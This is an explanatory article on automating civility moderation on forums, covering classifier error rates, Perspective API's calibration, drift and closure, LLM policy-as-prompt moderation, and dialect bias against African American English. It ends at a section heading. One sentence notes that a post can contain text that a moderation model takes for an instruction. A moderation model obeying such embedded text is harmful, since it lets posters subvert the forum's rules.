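# Can AI moderation replace human judgement in enforcing civility on forums?

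## What enforcing civility involves and how its automation is measured

Content moderation means deciding which posts stay on a website and who may keep posting. On discussion forums and in news comment sections, much of it concerns civility, meaning whether members insult, threaten or demean one another. On early forums, people did this by reading the posts. Software now does much of the sorting and some of the removing, and some sites use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to apply their written rules. Whether software can replace human judgement depends on the part of a moderator's job in question.

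### Who moderates

Many forum moderators are volunteers. Reddit consists of more than a million communities called subreddits, many of them dormant, and unpaid members run each one by writing its rules, removing posts and banning people. News publishers and large platforms also pay moderators, often through outside contractors, to apply the company's guidelines. The platform's own employees have authority over both groups. Reddit's staff set a content policy for the whole site and can close a community. In June 2015, the company shut five subreddits for harassing individuals (Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues, 2018, *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*).

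Members notice removals most, but moderators also approve posts that a filter has caught by mistake, explain removals, ban repeat offenders and argue with each other about what the rules should be. Little of this is visible from outside, so Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022), in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, collected the private logs of 126 subreddits, which held more than 800,000 actions by some 900 human moderators. They timed each action by the gap since the previous one and scaled the result up to all of Reddit. They estimate that the site's volunteer moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020.

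A small share of moderators put in most of those hours. The median moderator in the sample spent ten seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth spent 3 to 40 minutes a day each and did 68% of the work. The estimate is also a minimum, because the log omits time spent answering members' messages and deliberating with fellow moderators. The log therefore makes the job look like mostly removals and approvals.

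### Written rules and unwritten norms

A civility norm is a community's expectation, written or not, about how members treat each other in discussion. Many communities don't write theirs down. When Fiesler and colleagues examined 1,000 fairly popular subreddits in late 2016, only 523 had any rules. Of those, 40% had a rule about what sort of person to be (usually "be civil", sometimes in cruder words), 24% had a rule against harassment and 20% had one against hate speech. About half mentioned consequences, most often removal or a ban. Only 3% of the 3,789 rules appeared word for word on more than one subreddit.

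The rule "Be civil" leaves whoever enforces it to decide nearly everything about what counts as civil. In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) inferred these unwritten norms from what moderators removed. They took 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits had removed over ten months and trained a separate program on each subreddit's removals. They then ran every comment through all the programs to estimate what each community would have done with the others' comments. Finally, they grouped subreddits whose programs tended to agree and identified by hand the norms that the shared removals reflected.

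A few norms held almost everywhere: no personal attacks, no misogyny, no racist or homophobic abuse. Others held only in certain groups of subreddits, including norms against mocking someone's religion or nationality, hostility to immigrants, and comments that only said thanks. Some norms belonged to one community or very few. AskHistorians moderators, for instance, remove jokes, bare links and short answers, as the researcher Sarah Gilbert, who is one of them, describes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026).

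Most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found had no counterpart in the written rules, so a newcomer or a program that relies only on those rules will miss them. A program trained on past removals will learn the norms behind them, including a nearly universal ban on criticising moderators. The researchers call this ban problematic.

### Rudeness, intolerance and toxicity

People who complain about incivility online can mean a swear word or a call to strip a minority of its rights. In *Beyond Incivility*, Rossini separates these by whether the offence lies in the tone or the substance. She defines incivility as a feature, such as a vulgar word or an insult, that the writer could delete without changing the point of the comment. With intolerance, the point itself is the offence, whether it attacks people because of their race, religion, sex or other group membership, threatens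 violence, or claims that some group should lose its rights. One of her examples is the view that people on welfare should have no vote, which a commenter can express politely.

Rossini's two coders classified 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015, some from Facebook and some from news sites. They marked 37.8% as uncivil and 7.8% as intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant ones were civil in tone. A perfect incivility detector that removed every comment it flagged would have deleted more than a third of the discussion, including many comments with no intolerance in them (about nine in ten of those removed), and left up nearly half of the intolerant comments.

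Some of that rude talk was worth having. In Rossini's statistical models, incivility was about 30% more likely where commenters disagreed and 61% more likely where they gave reasons for an opinion. It was less common in direct replies to other users, which suggests that much of it was aimed at politicians and events rather than fellow commenters. She adds that people in power use calls for civility to discredit protest movements. This is evidence against the idea that rude threads are worthless, though it doesn't prove that swearing improves an argument, and Rossini cites research in which uncivil discussion drives away people who dislike conflict. A politics forum may want to keep such threads and a support group for the bereaved probably won't, but both would be setting a civility norm.

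Most moderation software predicts toxicity rather than incivility or intolerance. Toxicity is usually defined as rude or disrespectful text likely to drive people out of a discussion. Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, uses this label. The definition mixes a judgement of tone with a guess about effect, and it can cover a heated argument about taxes as well as a racial slur. Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, argues that the word is useful only when tied to a particular norm that a comment has broken. A moderator can't tell from a high toxicity score alone which rule is at stake, or whether the forum has such a rule.

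### What "replace" means: the four tasks

A moderator's judgement covers at least four tasks, and software may be fit for one of them and hopeless at another.

The simplest part of enforcing civility is applying a rule to a clear case. If someone calls another member a racial slur on a forum that bans slurs, the moderators would not need to discuss it.

A moderator can't decide a doubtful case from the words of the post alone. The post may be sarcastic, a mock insult between friends, or a quotation of abuse the writer received. It may just be angry, on a forum whose only relevant rule is "be civil". So the moderator also looks at the thread, the people in it and what the community usually tolerates. Sometimes two moderators, human or automated, take opposite actions on the same post, which makes it a disputed case.

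When a member appeals a decision, someone has to review it, give a reason, and be willing to reverse it. Gilbert writes that her own team has banned real people after mistaking them for bots, and that some people withdrew from the community after being falsely accused, even though it has an appeals system.

Setting the rule means deciding what the community forbids, and changing the rule when it works badly. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, counts developing norms, resolving conflicts and governing the platform as part of their work, alongside enforcement.

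Software replaces human judgement in a task when its decision takes effect without a person reviewing the case first. If it only flags posts for a person to review, it assists. A forum can let software decide all the clear cases and leave the rest to people, so the claim that "AI moderates" a forum is almost meaningless unless we know which of these tasks the AI performs.

### Three kinds of system and three settings

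The oldest tool is the keyword filter, a rule that acts on posts containing a listed word or pattern. Reddit's AutoModerator, which each subreddit's volunteers configure, works this way. A keyword filter is fast, and anyone can see why it acted. But it cannot distinguish a slur from a complaint about being called one, and it misses deliberate misspellings unless someone has listed them too.

A classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to assign a text to a category or give it a score. People first mark thousands of comments as, for example, toxic or not toxic, and training then adjusts the program until its scores match those labels. A classifier can detect an insult that contains no word on a banned list. But the labels define what it detects, so a forum that changes its rules may need new labels and retraining.

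With a language model, the forum can skip that step. It writes its rules into the model's instructions in plain words, adds the post, and asks whether the post breaks them. This method is called policy-as-prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a basic version that supplies only the policy text, and a fuller one that adds examples of posts that do and do not break it. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), the method is attractive because a moderator can change the system's behaviour by editing a sentence. The same paper considers it too unstable to rely on alone, partly because a post can contain text that the model takes for an instruction. *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that small changes in a policy's wording can also flip the decision on the same post. A volunteer who tidies up a rule's phrasing may therefore change which posts it covers without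 meaning to.

These systems can run in three settings. They can flag a post for review but leave it visible in the meantime, which Barnoy calls "publish-and-moderate", or hold it until a moderator approves it, which he calls "hold-and-moderate". They can also remove it without human review. Many sites combine settings according to how confident the system is. A forum might remove everything that scores above 0.95, send scores between 0.6 and 0.95 to a moderator, and publish the rest. This is hybrid moderation, in which software sorts or decides some posts and people decide the others. On that forum, a violation that scores 0.3 will not reach a moderator unless a user reports it.

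### Why forums automate

Human moderators on a large site miss most of what they are supposed to catch. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022) estimated that 6.25% of comments on 97 of the most popular subreddits in 2016, and 4.28% in 2020–21, broke at least one of eight widely shared norms, such as those against personal attacks and bigotry. Even counting AutoModerator's removals, moderators removed only about one in twenty of these violations in the earlier period and one in ten in the later one. Some of the rest were left up on purpose, because some subreddits allow vulgar language, but the gap is still far too large for a few more volunteers to close.

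Speed also matters. Moderators mostly react to reports, as Park and colleagues note, and an abusive comment stays visible to its target until a moderator acts on it. Software can act as soon as a comment is posted.

Moderation also takes a toll on moderators. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 contract moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America, and followed a smaller American group. In each sample, about 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression. These moderators reviewed graphic images and video as well as text, so the figures do not apply directly to someone who reads insults on a hobby forum. Poor workplace culture was also associated with worse depression, so employers could reduce some of the harm without automation.

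The better evidence on volunteers concerns exhaustion. In *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?*, Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed moderators of Facebook groups and subreddits, and their explanation centres on burnout and conflict. Gilbert calls the work "stressful, unsupported, and profoundly un-fun", and since 2022 it has included removing posts written by AI. Li and colleagues value the hours of Reddit's volunteer moderators at $3.4 million a year, about 3% of the company's 2019 revenue. Because Reddit doesn't pay these moderators, and volunteer forums in general pay no wages, automation there mainly saves moderators' time. In research that Barnoy reviews, paid moderators similarly hoped that machines would take over the repetitive "cleaning" and leave them time to look after the discussion.

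### Measuring the errors

A classifier usually gives each post a score, and the system acts on posts that score above a threshold chosen by the forum. Its errors are either false positives, which are acceptable posts it treats as violations, or false negatives, which are violations it does not act on. Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

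Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags wrongly. This rate can sound small and mislead people, because acceptable posts are so numerous that even a low rate can produce many wrong flags.

On a forum with 10,000 comments a day and a base rate of 2%, meaning that 2% of comments break the rules, there are 200 violations and 9,800 acceptable comments. A system with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would correctly flag 180 violations and miss 20. It would also flag 490 acceptable comments. Only 180 of its 670 flags would be correct, so its precision would be about 27%, even though its recall and false positive rate sound respectable.

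Cutting the false positive rate to 1% reduces the wrong flags to 98 and raises precision to 65%, a bigger improvement than any plausible gain in recall could produce. Precision also rises with the base rate, as the same calculation shows when applied to the rates Park and colleagues measured on Reddit.

| Share of comments that break the rules | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
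|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 4.28% (Reddit, 2020–21) | 5% | 385 | 479 | 45% |
| 6.25% (Reddit, 2016) | 5% | 563 | 469 | 55% |

The 1% row in the table overstates how well the system would perform, because it holds recall at 90%. A forum that lowers its false-positive rate to 1% by raising its threshold will miss more violations. If recall fell to 60%, the system would make 120 correct flags and 98 wrong ones a day, and 80 violations a day would stay up.

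Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless at these base rates. The system with the 5% false positive rate classifies 94.9% of the 10,000 comments correctly, while a system that never flags anything classifies 98% correctly. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), and it is high only when both are. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for violations and acceptable comments, so the rare category counts as much as the common one. For the 5% system, F1 is 0.41 on violations and 0.97 on acceptable comments, and macro-F1 is 0.69. The system that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of just under 0.50.

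All these figures depend on labels that people supplied as the correct answers. Who supplied them hardly matters in clear cases, but in disputed cases "accuracy" means agreement with those particular people, and Barnoy warns against treating even professional moderators as a neutral standard. Studies therefore also measure how far people agree with each other, commonly with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

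Suppose two moderators each remove 10% of comments and agree on 90% of all decisions. By chance, they would both remove 1% of comments and both keep 81%, agreeing on 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Kappa reflects their agreement better than the 90% figure does, since only half of the comments each moderator removes are also removed by the other. When Fiesler and colleagues sorted subreddit rules into types, a less contentious task than judging insults, their coders reached a kappa of at least 0.65.

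The effect of an error depends on whether the system flags comments for review or removes them. If the 5% system flags them, moderators read 670 comments a day instead of 10,000 and still see nine in ten violations. At ten seconds per comment, that takes under two hours instead of nearly 28. Park and colleagues took this approach in their own study. They tuned classifiers to a recall of 0.99, accepted many wrong flags, and had people check a sample of the flagged comments. If the same system removes comments instead, 490 acceptable ones disappear every day. If one in ten of their writers objects, the forum receives 49 justified appeals a day.

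## Perspective API: one toxicity score for many forums, 2017 to 2026

Perspective API has been the standard toxicity classifier for most of the past decade. A website sends it a comment, gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and decides what to do with the comment. Newspapers, hobby forums and Reddit have used it, although their standards of civility are very different. Its owner, Jigsaw, will switch it off on 31 December 2026.

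### From Wikipedia to the comment section

Jigsaw started in 2010 as Google Ideas. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video-game world. The staff concluded that abuse silences people and that moderators could not keep up with it by reading every comment themselves.

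Jigsaw then worked with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and each other's edits on talk pages, where the site forbids personal attacks. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took 115,737 of the 63 million English talk-page comments and paid crowd workers, hired online for small tasks, to mark those containing a personal attack. About ten workers judged each comment. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were marked as attacks by most of the workers who judged them. That was too few to train a classifier, so the researchers added 78,126 comments that users blocked for personal attacks had posted around the time of their blocks. In that group the rate was 16.9%.

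The researchers treated some workers' labels as the correct answers, then compared how well the finished classifier and the pooled votes of other workers predicted them. The classifier did as well as three pooled workers. That is good for a simple program, but the workers agreed only moderately with each other (0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa), and they were not the administrators who enforce Wikipedia's rule.

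Perspective opened to the public in 2017, with toxicity as its main score. By then Jigsaw had a second partner, the New York Times, which shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. Jigsaw used them to build a separate set of scores, including one for how likely the Times would be to reject a comment. Other news outlets then used that score on their own readers' comments. The score was based on rough tags. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments carried the single tag "inflammatory", and that his team would have made finer distinctions if it had known the tags would later be used to train a program.

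Many publishers used Perspective through third-party commenting software. Coral, a commenting system that Vox Media bought in 2019, had it built in and served nearly 50 publishers in 12 countries, including the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. OpenWeb, another supplier of comment sections, also used Perspective. Reddit did too, according to a Jigsaw manager in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*. Some requests came from researchers and AI developers, so this figure is not the number of forum comments it moderated.

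Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute Perspective's spread to several things besides accuracy. It was free, required no text preparation, and was associated with Google, Wikimedia and the New York Times. It also returned a score in about a tenth of a second, fast enough to score a comment before it appeared. A small forum with no budget or programmers had few alternatives apart from a keyword filter.

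### From a comment to a decision

The toxicity score is based on ratings from crowd workers, who judge comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They see each comment without the conversation around it. At least ten people rate each comment, and Jigsaw merges their ratings into a single label.

Training then fits a program to those labels. The best classifier in *Ex Machina* worked from short runs of letters, which helped it recognise misspelled insults. Later versions turned each word into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words of similar meaning, and passed these to a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single model that reads raw characters and covers many languages. Its training set held 38 million records, drawn from comments that websites had sent to Perspective and people had later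 labelled by hand. Jigsaw launched the model in December 2021 for ten new languages and initially left English on the older system.

The model's input is only the text. Wulczyn and colleagues chose this because anyone could then probe the model by typing in a sentence, and it would work on sites other than Wikipedia. But "you're dead" gets the same score from a stalker as from an opponent in a chess forum. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a finding by Talas and Hutchings that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. An insult in the third paragraph of a long post could therefore go unscored.

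Perspective returns a toxicity score and, on request, scores for narrower attributes such as threat, insult and profanity. The website sets the threshold and chooses the action. In Coral, the default threshold was 0.8. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* explains that a commenter whose text scored above it got a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version scored below 0.8, it appeared normally; otherwise, Coral held it until a moderator accepted or rejected it.

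Discourse, a company whose software runs many independent forums, offered a similar plugin. It suggested a threshold of about 0.85 for warning the writer and 0.9 for flagging a published post to moderators. It told administrators that the standard score reacted to friendly swearing, and that they could switch to a "severe toxicity" score trained to pick out only the worst comments. The forum of ClassicPress, a website-building program, announced in *Perspective API* that it had turned the plugin on and would need to fine-tune it to avoid false positives.

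In all these arrangements, software sorts comments and people decide what to do with them, as Perspective's maker, Jigsaw, recommended. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because models like Perspective "will always make some mistakes". So it never offered Perspective as a replacement for a moderator's judgement on doubtful cases.

### Two definitions of toxicity

The public definition of toxicity, in Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave. The crowd workers' instructions required only one or the other. They were to count a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

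The two versions classify some ordinary forum posts differently. A furious rant about a minister is toxic under the workers' instructions because it is rude, but it doesn't meet the public definition if nobody leaves the discussion. A polite user who answers every question with a lecture may drive people away without being rude, and his posts also count as toxic only under the instructions. Moderators who read the definition on Jigsaw's website and thought it suited their forum were using a classifier trained on a broader one.

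Whether a comment is "likely to make someone leave" is also hard for anyone to judge from the comment alone. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. Some readers evidently stay because of the hostility, so the likelihood of leaving depends on the reader as much as on the text. A forum may still want to remove such posts because they are uncivil.

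People also apply the same short definition differently. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave five trained annotators Jigsaw's public definition and the same 1,000 tweets, all aimed at candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. One annotator found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103. Such judgements vary partly with people's experience. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Perspective merges these differences into one number, so a support forum for gay teenagers gets the same score for a comment as a forum for football fans. Each forum can move its threshold, but it can't make the classifier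 rank mockery above swearing, even if its members mind mockery more.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes in a question on the code-sharing site GitHub, explains the score using the example comment "You are an idiot". If it scores 0.8, eight out of ten people would see it as toxic. On most forums, the chance that a comment with this score is a violation is far below 80%, although a moderator who sees 0.8 next to a comment in the queue will naturally assume it is 80%.

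The reason is that Jigsaw normalised its scores against a set of comments that was half toxic, and no ordinary forum has such a high base rate. Hartmann and colleagues report this normalisation from Jigsaw's technical documentation. Vidgen and colleagues understood its purpose as keeping 0.8 usable as a threshold after each update of the model.

Suppose a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity on the even set, which had one acceptable comment for each toxic one. Among comments with that score, toxic ones would then outnumber acceptable ones by four to one. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, there are 49 acceptable comments for each toxic one. If both kinds of comment score as they did on the even set, the ratio at 0.8 falls to 4:49, so a comment with that score has a 4 in 53 chance of being toxic, or about 7.5%.

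For a score s and base rate b, the chance is sb / (sb + (1 − s)(1 − b)). The table applies this formula to a few scores and base rates, including the rate of attacks on Wikipedia and Park and colleagues' estimate of the rate of norm violations on Reddit. It treats every Reddit violation as if it were toxic.

| Share of comments that are toxic | Chance at a score of 0.8 | Chance at 0.9 | Chance at 0.98 |
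|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the even set) | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 6.25% (Reddit, 2016) | 21% | 38% | 77% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.9% (Wikipedia) | 3.5% | 7.6% | 31% |

On the 2% forum, a comment would need a score of about 0.995 to have an 80% chance of being toxic. These figures are for comments with exactly the score shown. A queue of everything above 0.8 also contains comments that score 0.95 or 0.99, so a larger share of it will be toxic than the figure in the 0.8 column.

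The table rests on an assumption, but Vidgen and colleagues measured the same effect directly. They picked their 1,000 tweets evenly across the range of Perspective scores, 50 from each step of 0.05, and compared each score with the majority verdict of the five annotators. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a 20% chance that a tweet was toxic. They then fitted a curve to convert scores into realistic probabilities, which cut the average squared error on held-back tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. Any forum could do the same by labelling a few hundred of its own comments, but volunteer moderators would first have to know about the problem.

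Perspective was much better at ranking comments. Lees and colleagues measured how often a toxic comment outscored an acceptable one in a sample of English comments from its real traffic. This happened about 97% of the time with both the existing system and the new model. A forum that finds its threshold by trial and error, raising it until the queue is manageable, relies only on this ranking and can ignore what the score is supposed to mean. Problems arise when the forum takes a threshold of 0.8 from a manual, or when a moderator with 200 comments to review trusts the score over a first impression.

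### The evidence for and against

Perspective's errors matter beyond forums because many researchers relied on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other systems with it, 50 used it to measure hostility in online discussion for social science, 61 used it to grade the output of language models, 29 used it to filter those models' training text, and 18 critiqued it. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was never fit for such a central role.

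Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with human coders who were looking for political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best possible threshold, Perspective reached an F1 score of only 0.33, which is what a system would get if a third of its flags were right and it found a third of the violations. This was a hard test, and far from a comment section. Politicians can be uncivil without sounding rude, for instance by calling opponents traitors, and Jigsaw never claimed that Perspective could detect that. The result is a good reason not to use a toxicity score to enforce a norm about fair political argument, but it is little evidence of how well Perspective catches "you're an idiot" under a news story.

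Hartmann and colleagues also collect findings that Perspective overrated the toxicity of African American English, reclaimed slurs, posts that argue against hatred and harmless mentions of identity terms such as "gay". Scores varied by language too, with one insult scoring 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Outsiders could measure these gaps but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not publish who the labellers were or exactly which texts they had read.

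The same review also contains much of the case for Perspective. When Tonneau and colleagues tested hate-speech detection on a representative day of Twitter posts, Perspective did badly but still beat the models that academics had built. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, guidance on thresholds and several training sets. It also reported the problem with identity terms itself and then held a public competition to reduce it, which is rare for a commercial provider. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason so many of Perspective's faults are known, and that nobody has comparable evidence about closed competitors. A forum that chose a closed product in 2018 might have had worse results without knowing it.

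The fair comparison for Perspective is with whatever a forum would have used instead. It was probably better than a word list for choosing which comments a volunteer moderator read first, and each mistake took a few seconds of the volunteer's time. But for deciding on its own which comments stayed up, it had faults that no score threshold could fix.

### Changes without notice

Jigsaw kept retraining the classifier because slang changes and the early versions had known biases. But users could not stay on an old version, and Jigsaw warned that scores might change without notice because it could not announce every update.

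Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed over time. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to provoke language models into abusive replies. Each sentence is split into an opening and a continuation, both of which Perspective had scored by September 2020. In February 2023 they sent the same text to Perspective again. About 10,000 openings that had counted as toxic, with a score above 0.5, no longer did, and 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic openings, a figure that Hartmann and colleagues repeat, but its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

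The change was larger at higher scores. About 25,000 full sentences in the collection originally scored 0.75 or more, but only 5,228 did when rescored. A forum that kept its threshold at 0.75 would have flagged about a fifth as many of these sentences in 2023 as in 2020.

The drop was probably smaller on a forum's everyday comments. The collection's sentences were chosen by their old scores, a quarter of them from the top of the range, so many were bound to be ones the old version had overrated. Almost any revision would have lowered those scores. Selection can't explain the whole drop, though. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of 37 language models on a public benchmark that was barely six months old. The share of output rated toxic changed for 13 of them, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd for the same text.

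This comparison between versions of Perspective doesn't prove that the scores got worse, since some of the 10,000 openings were surely false positives that Jigsaw had corrected. But if a forum's queue shrank by a third one spring, its moderators could not tell whether members had become more polite or the classifier had become more lenient. Moderators who had spent weeks finding the right threshold had no way to know that they needed to do it again.

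### The closure and what replaces it

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities, lower demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw's move to "new challenges". Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February 2026. It is offering no direct help with migration, though it mentions that there are other tools inspired by Perspective.

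Discourse had begun to move away from toxicity scores before the announcement. As well as the Perspective plugin, it had built in Detoxify, a free classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. Detoxify suited forums run by brands, which wanted no rudeness at all, but it was too strict for more relaxed communities and produced too many flags there. Discourse therefore planned to replace it with a language model whose instructions each forum's administrators could rewrite. When users of the Perspective plugin asked what to do about the closure, Falco (2026), a member of staff, confirmed in *Discourse Google Perspective API* in January that they should switch to the same method.

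Discourse's toxicity detection uses a written moderation policy as the prompt for a language model. *Toxiciteitsdetectie instellen in uw community*, Discourse's guide for administrators, provides a prompt to copy. The prompt lists ten kinds of toxic post and ten kinds of good one, warns about hard cases such as sarcasm and venting, and instructs the model to answer only "toxic" or "positive", with "positive" as the default in uncertain cases. The administrator chooses whether posts labelled toxic stay visible and go to the review queue, or whether the software hides them, deletes them or silences their authors, with a moderator reviewing the case afterwards. The guide warns that the model will make mistakes and that running it on every post can be expensive.

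During 2026 Discourse began directing customers to Workflows, a tool that lets administrators connect triggers, conditions and AI decisions on a diagram. The company describes the "decision models" it provides for this as very cheap and includes them in every hosting plan. To use the earlier triage tool, forums that run the software on their own servers have had to find and pay for a language model themselves. One administrator objected on the plugin's page that Gemini Flash 2.0, a Google language model, wasn't good enough for his community and that Perspective was the only toxicity tool he had. Staff replied that his model was several versions out of date.

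Forums that switch from Perspective can decide for themselves what counts as toxic, which Perspective never let them do. But a forum that copies Discourse's sample instructions without reading them is only replacing Jigsaw's standard with Discourse's. Those instructions are much broader than Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, covering condescension, off-topic posts and the spreading of rumours.

For nine years an outside company, Jigsaw, set the working standard of civility on many forums, changed it without telling them, and has now withdrawn it. The forums' own rules may have stayed the same, but they did not determine which comments reached a moderator. Language models remove only part of this dependence, because the model usually belongs to another company. Hartmann and colleagues note that OpenAI may change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the service's name, and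 that people who write policy prompts track versions no more carefully than Jigsaw did. For research benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts, a precaution that would suit forums equally well. A forum could use a few hundred old comments and its moderators' decisions on them to at least see when its standard had moved.

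## African American English and the false flagging of dialect

A classifier with a low overall false positive rate can still wrongly flag one group of a forum's members far more often than others. The best-documented case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. For example, "She at the library studying" is grammatical AAE for "She is at the library studying". Some AAE expressions contain words that outsiders take for obscenities. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, a score of 0.95.

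### What the 2019 studies found

That pair comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), who investigated the source of such scores in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Twitter users don't state their dialect, so the researchers inferred it with a program that Blodgett and colleagues built in 2016 from about 60 million tweets with location data. Blodgett and colleagues matched the tweets to census figures on the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods they came from, and the program learned which words were typical of each population. It estimates the probability that a new tweet is in AAE or "white-aligned" English. The estimates are a rough guide to dialect, but they predict race poorly, with a correlation of only 0.21 with whether users described themselves as African American.

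The team applied the program to two collections of tweets, both labelled by crowd workers, that researchers often use to train hate-speech classifiers. Davidson and colleagues had gathered the first, about 25,000 tweets, in 2017 by searching for terms on an online list of hate speech. Founta and colleagues had published the second, about 100,000 tweets, in 2018. The probability that a tweet was AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.36 with "abusive" in the second.

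Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its mistakes on tweets it had not seen. Among tweets that annotators had not marked as offensive, the first classifier labelled 46.3% of those in AAE offensive, against 9.0% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets not marked as abusive, the second classifier labelled 26.0% of those in AAE abusive, against 4.5% of white-aligned ones. Among tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, the second classifier labelled 30.5% of the white-aligned ones normal, but only 4.2% of those in AAE.

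The 46.3% figure became well known, but it rests on a small sample. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) found that annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets in the same collection's test portion as toxic, leaving only 49 acceptable ones. The 26.0% figure is more reliable. The gap may also be smaller in everyday conversation than in collections full of abusive words. Perspective's scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. Even a weak correlation can matter, though, because a forum acts only on the few comments with very high scores.

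Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) repeated the test in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, using a simpler classifier and five datasets. Davidson and Weber had helped create one of the datasets, and the others came from Waseem and Hovy, Waseem alone, Golbeck and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues. The researchers trained a classifier on each dataset, then ran it on random samples of tweets by people who wrote mostly in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English.

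| Training data | Label | AAE tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and colleagues, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

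Nobody had checked which of the sampled tweets were abusive, so these figures are not false positive rates, and part of the gap could reflect a real difference between the samples. To narrow this down, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing the same word. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "a", which many Black Americans use casually and which was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets. Among tweets containing it, most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labelled 58% of the AAE tweets hate speech, against 65% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 7.4% of the AAE tweets hate speech and only 2.7% of the others. A few frequent words therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

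### From the annotator to the removed comment

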